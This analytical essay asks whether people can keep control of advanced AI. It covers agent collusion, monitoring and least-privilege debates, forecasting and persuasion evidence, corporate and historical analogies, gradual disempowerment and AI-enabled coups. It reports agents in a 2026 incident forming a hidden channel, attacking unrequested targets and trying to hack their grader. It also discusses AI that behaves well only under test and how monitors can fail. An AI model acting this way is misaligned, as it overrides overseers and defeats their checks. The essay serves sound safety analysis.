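AI systems may still be able to coordinate against people. In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues divided the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The sepsis teams are an example of miscoordination, and the agents that cancelled one another's jobs were in conflict. Collusion is harmful because the agents cooperate successfully. Neither of the team experiments gave agents a common goal that their overseers opposed, so neither measured how well agents would collude.

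A few sentences of instructions or an appointed leader was also enough to prevent much of the agents' failure to coordinate, and agents that wanted to coordinate could perhaps appoint a leader themselves. Groups of agents already do some difficult work well. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used many agents working together to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software weaknesses substantially more often than single agents did.

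The best evidence of agents cooperating against their developer's wishes comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents improvised a message board. Amodei describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, tried to hack the system that graded them and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The incident shows that agents can create their own communication channel, but it does not show that systems from different developers would help one another, because these agents all belonged to one company.

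Poor teamwork among AI agents may even help those that are working against people. If a company relied on its agents to report one another's misconduct, a plot could succeed without most of them joining, as long as they regarded it as outside their job. Many of the agents in the sepsis teams regarded the untreated patients that way.

### Will people see it coming?

The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks people will get plenty of warning. He expects many competing AI systems, with different developers and training, and sees no strong reason to think that even copies of the same system would automatically unite. In his view, the difficult part of coordination is combining many agents' messages and efforts without waste, and AI systems will get better at this gradually. If so, power will also become concentrated in groups of AI systems gradually, and people would notice the harm before it became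 extreme and could pull back. Barnett expects that when people do hand over control, AI systems will coordinate only modestly better than people, so smarter successors can deal with later problems.

Others expect societies of AI systems to coordinate far better than human ones. They imagine a single AI doctor that advises every patient in Britain's National Health Service. It would gain about three centuries of medical experience a day and could use what it learned from one patient to help all the others. Human doctors share what they learn through journals, conferences and professional associations, which takes years. On this view, AI systems would not have to be much cleverer than individual people to outdo them as a group.

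Developers do not normally make models that can pass what they have learned directly to one another, so they would have to build the ability described in the example, which may take considerable work. The argument is also reassuring in one way: if AI systems became powerful mainly by working together, each one might still be simple enough for people to understand when the group first became dangerous.

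Barnett's argument has a weakness too, because an ability that grows gradually can have sudden effects. Suppose a plan needs at least 60 out of 100 agents to do their part, and they act independently. If each does its part half the time, the plan has about a 3 per cent chance of success. If each does so 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 54 per cent, and at 70 per cent it is about 99 per cent. People would see coordination improve steadily if they measured how reliable each agent was, but if they only looked for successful plots, they would see almost none and then many.

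People would also have to act on what they saw. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about it. A company that sees its agents getting better at working together may be reluctant to pull back, because customers will pay for that ability. If its competitors keep selling such agents, people will have to solve their own coordination problem before they can benefit from Barnett's warning period.

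Existing experiments do not show which of the two views is right. Srinivasan and colleagues found gaps between teams and single agents, but the gaps showed no clear trend as models improved, and the teams were pursuing goals that people had set. In a better test, researchers would give a group of agents a common goal that their overseer opposes, let the agents communicate only in ways the overseer can read, and give teams of people the same task. They would repeat the test with each new generation of models and include groups that mix models from several developers.

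Barnett's view would gain support if the agents caught up with human teams over several generations and if incidents outside the laboratory were no worse than the tests had predicted. It would lose support if the agents went from well below human teams to far above them in one generation, or if someone found in a company's old records that agents had cooperated much better in secret than they ever had in a test.

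## Do the lessons from animals and human history apply to advanced AI?

AI should be easier to control than the stronger parties in the earlier cases, such as conquistadors, generals and financial advisers, because people can, to some extent, copy AI systems, rewrite their motives and switch them off. But AI systems may also become far more capable than any person, and if they take over people's work, strikes and refusals may no longer restrain the powerful.

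### Can people stop capability from becoming power?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in detail for the monitoring claim in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. In their account, people could lose control in two steps. Growing capability first gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems then act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step, while researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly try to prevent the second through *alignment*, which means giving AI systems goals that people can accept.

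Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations. Under the computer security principle of *least privilege*, the system can read the surgeons' calendars but not the payroll. The hospital audits the system before using it and every few months afterwards, and monitors it as it runs. If the system tries to cancel fifty operations at once, a *circuit breaker* stops it automatically, and staff can reverse what it has done. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon approve everything without reading it, or competitors would skip the check.

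Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give AI responsibility gradually. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone put such a machine in charge of a factory. This process should catch systems that fail openly, but a system that behaves well until it has enough power would pass every test. The mamluks served al-Salih loyally for years before they killed his son. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an important but ordinary engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect lies.

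Their analysis leaves out military AI, which they think needs a separate study. This is a large gap for anyone asking who ends up in charge, because armies turn capability into power more directly than hospitals do.

### Would these measures work against a much stronger system?

Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that auditing, monitoring and limited access are valuable while AI systems are close to human level, because these measures give people time to find something better. But it doubts that they would work against systems far above that level.

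The AI Futures Project borrows an analogy from the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that everyone's enemy is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or not Mossad. A good password is enough against ordinary criminals but useless against Mossad. The group argues that ordinary computer security relies on three assumptions: defenders know they can trust some of their own tools, attackers will put only limited effort into any one target, and attackers cannot overturn the legal order that protects the target. A hostile superintelligence could violate all three. Intelligence agencies, which face much more determined opponents than most companies, also try to make sure their own staff are loyal. The group therefore wants developers to build systems with no motive to harm people in the first place.

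This is a good argument against relying on passwords, but checking loyalty is also a kind of monitoring. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests in that time. Developers who try to align a system still have to check whether they have succeeded, which becomes harder as the system gets better at deceiving them. Alignment therefore has the best chance of avoiding the problem if developers achieve it while they can still check the result.

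The two sides also disagree about how fast people will give AI systems access to important work. Limiting each system to the access its task requires, known as least privilege, offers little protection if users keep granting more access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades where mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users determine how fast adoption happens, and cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

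They disagree mainly about how far AI will surpass people. The AI Futures Project accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI systems stayed limited and rarely acted on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They made two predictions that help test this view.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people already do some tasks about as well as they can be done, because the remaining errors are due to chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

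The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that pit AI systems, or bots, against ten professional forecasters. It combines the professionals' forecasts into a team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, the two teams had 99 questions in common, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. In the table, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The latest result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

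| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. By the summer, Wilson reports, only four did.

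In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the study compares improving machines with a "frozen human baseline". This objection does not apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where both sides forecast at the same time. An AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

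AI had therefore caught up with the best human teams by December 2026 but had not clearly overtaken them. The forecasting prediction has held so far, although the bots closed almost all of a large gap in about a year. If chance limits everyone to roughly human performance, the bots should now level off. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at that level, and points out that an observer in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits, whom superforecasters later surpassed. The next few tournaments should help settle this, though they also cover subjects such as business and sport. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that it is still unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

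Even if AI can never forecast much better than humans, for example by predicting the weather months ahead, that may have little bearing on whether humans can control it. Grace expects AI to have plenty of room for improvement in competitive tasks, where a player only has to be better than its opponent. A system trying to avoid detection, for instance, only has to hide better than its overseers search.

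The persuasion prediction is harder to check, because researchers can't ethically talk people into serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that participants in many persuasion tests lose nothing by being persuaded. But in a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, participants earned a little more money for correct answers in an online quiz, while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The model was more persuasive than the people in both cases, and the participants it misled earned less.

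This counts somewhat against the prediction, but the human persuaders were not trained experts and the sums were small. The participants also did not know they were acting against their own interests. Overseers could do the same without knowing it, because to gain more access, a system would only have to convince them that granting it was safe.

### Restricting AI or preparing for harm

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan discuss people's misuse of AI, for example to write malicious software. They oppose *nonproliferation*, in which governments try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading by restricting what companies may release. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best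 ones. They conclude that restrictions would delay the spread only briefly and would have to become steadily harsher to keep working.

They want governments to invest in resilience instead, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software and by screening orders for synthetic biology materials. Better defences would also hinder an AI system acting on its own. But in their examples from the history of computer security, attackers and defenders had access to the same tools. That would no longer be true if a hostile system were much more capable than any AI the defenders could trust.

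Resilience also requires legislators, agencies and companies to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not good at this. They may be right that this is a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but the next few generations of AI models could arrive before it improves.

### Why haven't corporations taken over?

Grace tests the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, such as profit, that differ from human welfare, and large ones can do far more than any individual. If having such goals and abilities were enough to prove that AI will take over, it would also prove that corporations will. Yet corporations have not taken over, and people mostly contain the problems corporations cause. Grace concludes that if something else makes corporations safe, the argument about AI has to include it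 and show that AI is different.

Corporations have not always been so easy to control. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India for about a century. But the British Parliament gradually tightened its supervision of the Company and took over its territories in 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857. The Company could not resist the state that had chartered it, although this did little to help the Indians it had ruled.

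The main reply to Grace is that corporations are made of people. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In 2014, researchers in West Virginia reported that some of the cars polluted far more on the road than in the tests. Volkswagen misled regulators about the reason for more than a year, until an employee disobeyed instructions and told them about the software. An AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be deceiving its overseers in much the same way. Researchers might catch it, as they caught Volkswagen, by measuring its behaviour outside tests. But if AI systems did all the work, there might be no employee to reveal the deception out of conscience or fear of prison.

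### How AI differs from a corporation

A corporation's plans are also limited to what its human staff can think of. Somebody in the company has usually understood each part of a plan, so an auditor with similar training can follow it with enough time and the right documents. An AI system could eventually make plans that no auditor could follow. The capability gap therefore makes human control harder to keep, and will make it harder still as AI improves. This also makes corporations a better guide to AI systems near human level than to ones far beyond it.

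Speed also puts people at a disadvantage. A system that worked 50 times as fast as a person could do about a year and a half of full-time work in the 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. A board that meets once a month could not keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that engineers already use narrow automatic tools to run the fast parts of a nuclear reactor while people control the whole, and that regulators introduced circuit breakers for share trading after a sudden crash in 2010. These tools work well when engineers know in advance what danger looks like, but they help less against a plan that looks harmless at every step.

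The ability to copy an AI system could help either the system or its developer. Anyone with the system's files and enough computers can make more copies, so a stolen copy could keep running after the developer had shut down the original. A company, by contrast, has to hire people to grow, and some of them may object to what it is doing. But a developer can run the same system through thousands of tests from an identical starting point, or go back to an earlier version if a new one turns out badly. Copying mostly benefits whoever controls the computers, so the developer's control depends heavily on how secure those computers are.

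People can inspect AI systems, which for now helps them keep control. Regulators can read a company's emails but not its managers' thoughts, whereas developers can read much of the reasoning an AI system writes down and can study its internal workings. But developers still understand those workings poorly, and the written reasoning may become less informative.

Retraining may be the greatest advantage people have over other principals. The owners of the block of flats could only pay, threaten or dismiss their manager, but developers can try to change an AI system's goals. This could work even on a system that punishment would not deter. However, retraining is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it, because developers first have to notice that something is wrong, and they may mistakenly reward a good imitation of honesty.

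Operators can also switch off an AI system in moments if they know where it is running, whereas a court may take years to close a large company. This gives people a strong advantage at first, but it may weaken as they come to depend on the system. In 2008, governments rescued banks that many voters wanted punished, because letting them fail would have hurt everyone who relied on them. For the same reason, a government might hesitate to switch off AI systems that ran its hospitals, payments and power grid.

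### Why checks on people might not restrain AI

The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden doubts that the checks people place on one another are as reliable as they look. He estimates that recent history has seen more than one civil war and one coup per country per century. The record of coups since 1950 fits his estimate. Finnveden thinks that technological and economic change drives such conflicts, so he would not be surprised by a civil war or coup if AI brought more than a century of change in a few years.

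People might enter that conflict with most of the world's wealth but no useful work to offer and no military power. They would also be an obvious target, since AI systems could easily tell people from machines. The systems would not even have to be united. Cortés and Pizarro both fought other Spaniards during their conquests.

The link between rapid change and violence is the weakest part of this argument. Rich democracies have changed enormously since 1950 with hardly any coups, which suggests that institutions matter more than the pace of change. But no country has yet changed as fast as Finnveden has in mind.

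He also gives two reasons why checks might work worse on AI systems than on people. First, the AI systems inside a company may all come from a few similar models, so a plot among them would be less likely to leak than one among thousands of people. Second, the systems may write the company's code, protect its networks and help train its next models, which would let them pass on their goals. A plot across the whole industry might then need only a deal among a handful of factions, and people often manage deals of that size. Such a plot would still be difficult if people could read or block the systems' messages.

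Finnveden's other reason is that people may eventually be unable to tell whether AI systems are planning an uprising. Developers could train a system to confirm or deny a conspiracy, but neither answer would be evidence. A second AI system could monitor the first. But if developers reward the monitor for warnings they find convincing, it has no reason to report an attack they could not recognise even after careful study. If several systems accused one another, people might not know which to believe. A system willing to expose a plot might then decide it would do better to join.

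However, people can sometimes protect themselves without knowing the truth. A king who can't tell whether his guards are loyal can still lock up the gunpowder. Finnveden acknowledges that people could similarly shut down every suspect system, but he expects them to be reluctant because they will badly want the work the systems do, and companies and countries will not want to fall behind their rivals.

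### What happens when rulers no longer need people

When Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin in 1920, a general strike forced him out within days because he needed the strikers. Suppose a ruler's economy produces 100 a year and people do 90 per cent of the work. A month-long general strike costs him 7.5, so a hated policy that would bring him 3 is worth pursuing only if the chance of a strike is below 40 per cent. If AI systems and robots take over most of the work and people do only 20 per cent of it, the same strike costs him less than 1.7, and he will pursue the policy even if he is certain that people will strike. In this example, the threat of a strike stops deterring him when people do less than 36 per cent of the work.

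Something similar happened on a small scale in August 1981, when about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. Few people had their skills, but supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who stayed at work kept enough planes flying. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 strikers, and the strike failed.

The arithmetic may understate people's power, because it gives all work equal weight. If the last human workers maintained the power stations, a few thousand of them could stop everything. But a ruler who knew this would have good reason to automate those jobs next.

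### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot work without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

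The changes could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that run mostly on AI might use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. Companies and states that kept people in important roles would fall behind those that did not, so competition could be enough to drive these changes even if no AI system plotted against anyone or broke any rule.

States funded by oil offer a partial test, because they depend less on their taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on its taxpayers. But Norway's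 government still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and civil service, whereas AI could do all of those jobs.

Another objection is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in rich democracies listen to them because they vote. People could likewise keep their votes and property after AI had taken their jobs. This is a strong point as long as someone enforces the law. Workers, soldiers and judges have a reason to protect pensioners' rights because they expect to grow old themselves, but AI systems would not have that reason to protect people's rights.

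Trustworthy AI advisers could also warn people that they were losing influence and help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore much weaker if alignment succeeds, but it still has some force, because a company that fully understands the danger may still prefer that its competitors slow down instead. Grace gives a different reason for hope. Employers may prefer people using simpler AI tools for jobs that require trust, because they don't understand the values of AI systems well enough to rely on them.

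One thought experiment questions whether people should be reassured that AI will start out in human service and gain influence gradually. It imagines that in 1500, European explorers reach Atlantis, an island whose cliffs make invasion impossible. The islanders' laws forbid them to learn foreign languages or how European inventions work. They bring in Europeans as servants, craftsmen and traders, and the newcomers do so well that by 1800 they outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run the whole economy. It is hard to believe the islanders would still be in charge, even though the newcomers could land only with their permission.

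The ban on learning represents people's inability to keep up with advanced AI. But the story leaves out people's main advantage, which is that they can shape an AI's motives before deploying it. The islanders could not do this with the newcomers before letting them in. The story shows that a transition isn't safe just because it is gradual, but it doesn't show that people would lose control of systems they had trained well.

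### Coups with AI soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few people could use AI to seize power. A president who tries this today needs the help of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems loyal only to the president could do their work instead. Someone could also give AI systems a secret loyalty during training, and the systems might pass it on to later models they helped to build. Or the head of an AI company could keep the most capable systems for a small group and use them for hacking, planning and weapons design.

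Machines built to obey one commander would give plotters a great advantage over those of the past, because the machines would not refuse to act or change sides the way some human soldiers did during the Soviet coup attempt of 1991.

A coup of this kind would probably be difficult now, because armies still consist mostly of people, and replacing them would take years and be hard to hide. Other companies, countries and branches of the armed forces would also have their own AI systems. These obstacles will weaken if armies automate or one group gets far ahead in AI.

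AI could make coups harder. A system with the right training would refuse an illegal order, whereas a human officer might obey to protect their career. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules requiring such refusals, along with audits for secret loyalties and shared access to the most capable systems. But a president who controlled both the training and the audits could remove the refusals, so these safeguards work only if other people can check them.

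The plotters would also have to control their own AI systems. If sufficiently capable AI always escapes control, as the capability claim implies, a coup that relied on it might put the plotters in power only briefly. This should be little reassurance to people who fear a coup, because the plotters might believe they were in control until it was too late for everyone else as well.
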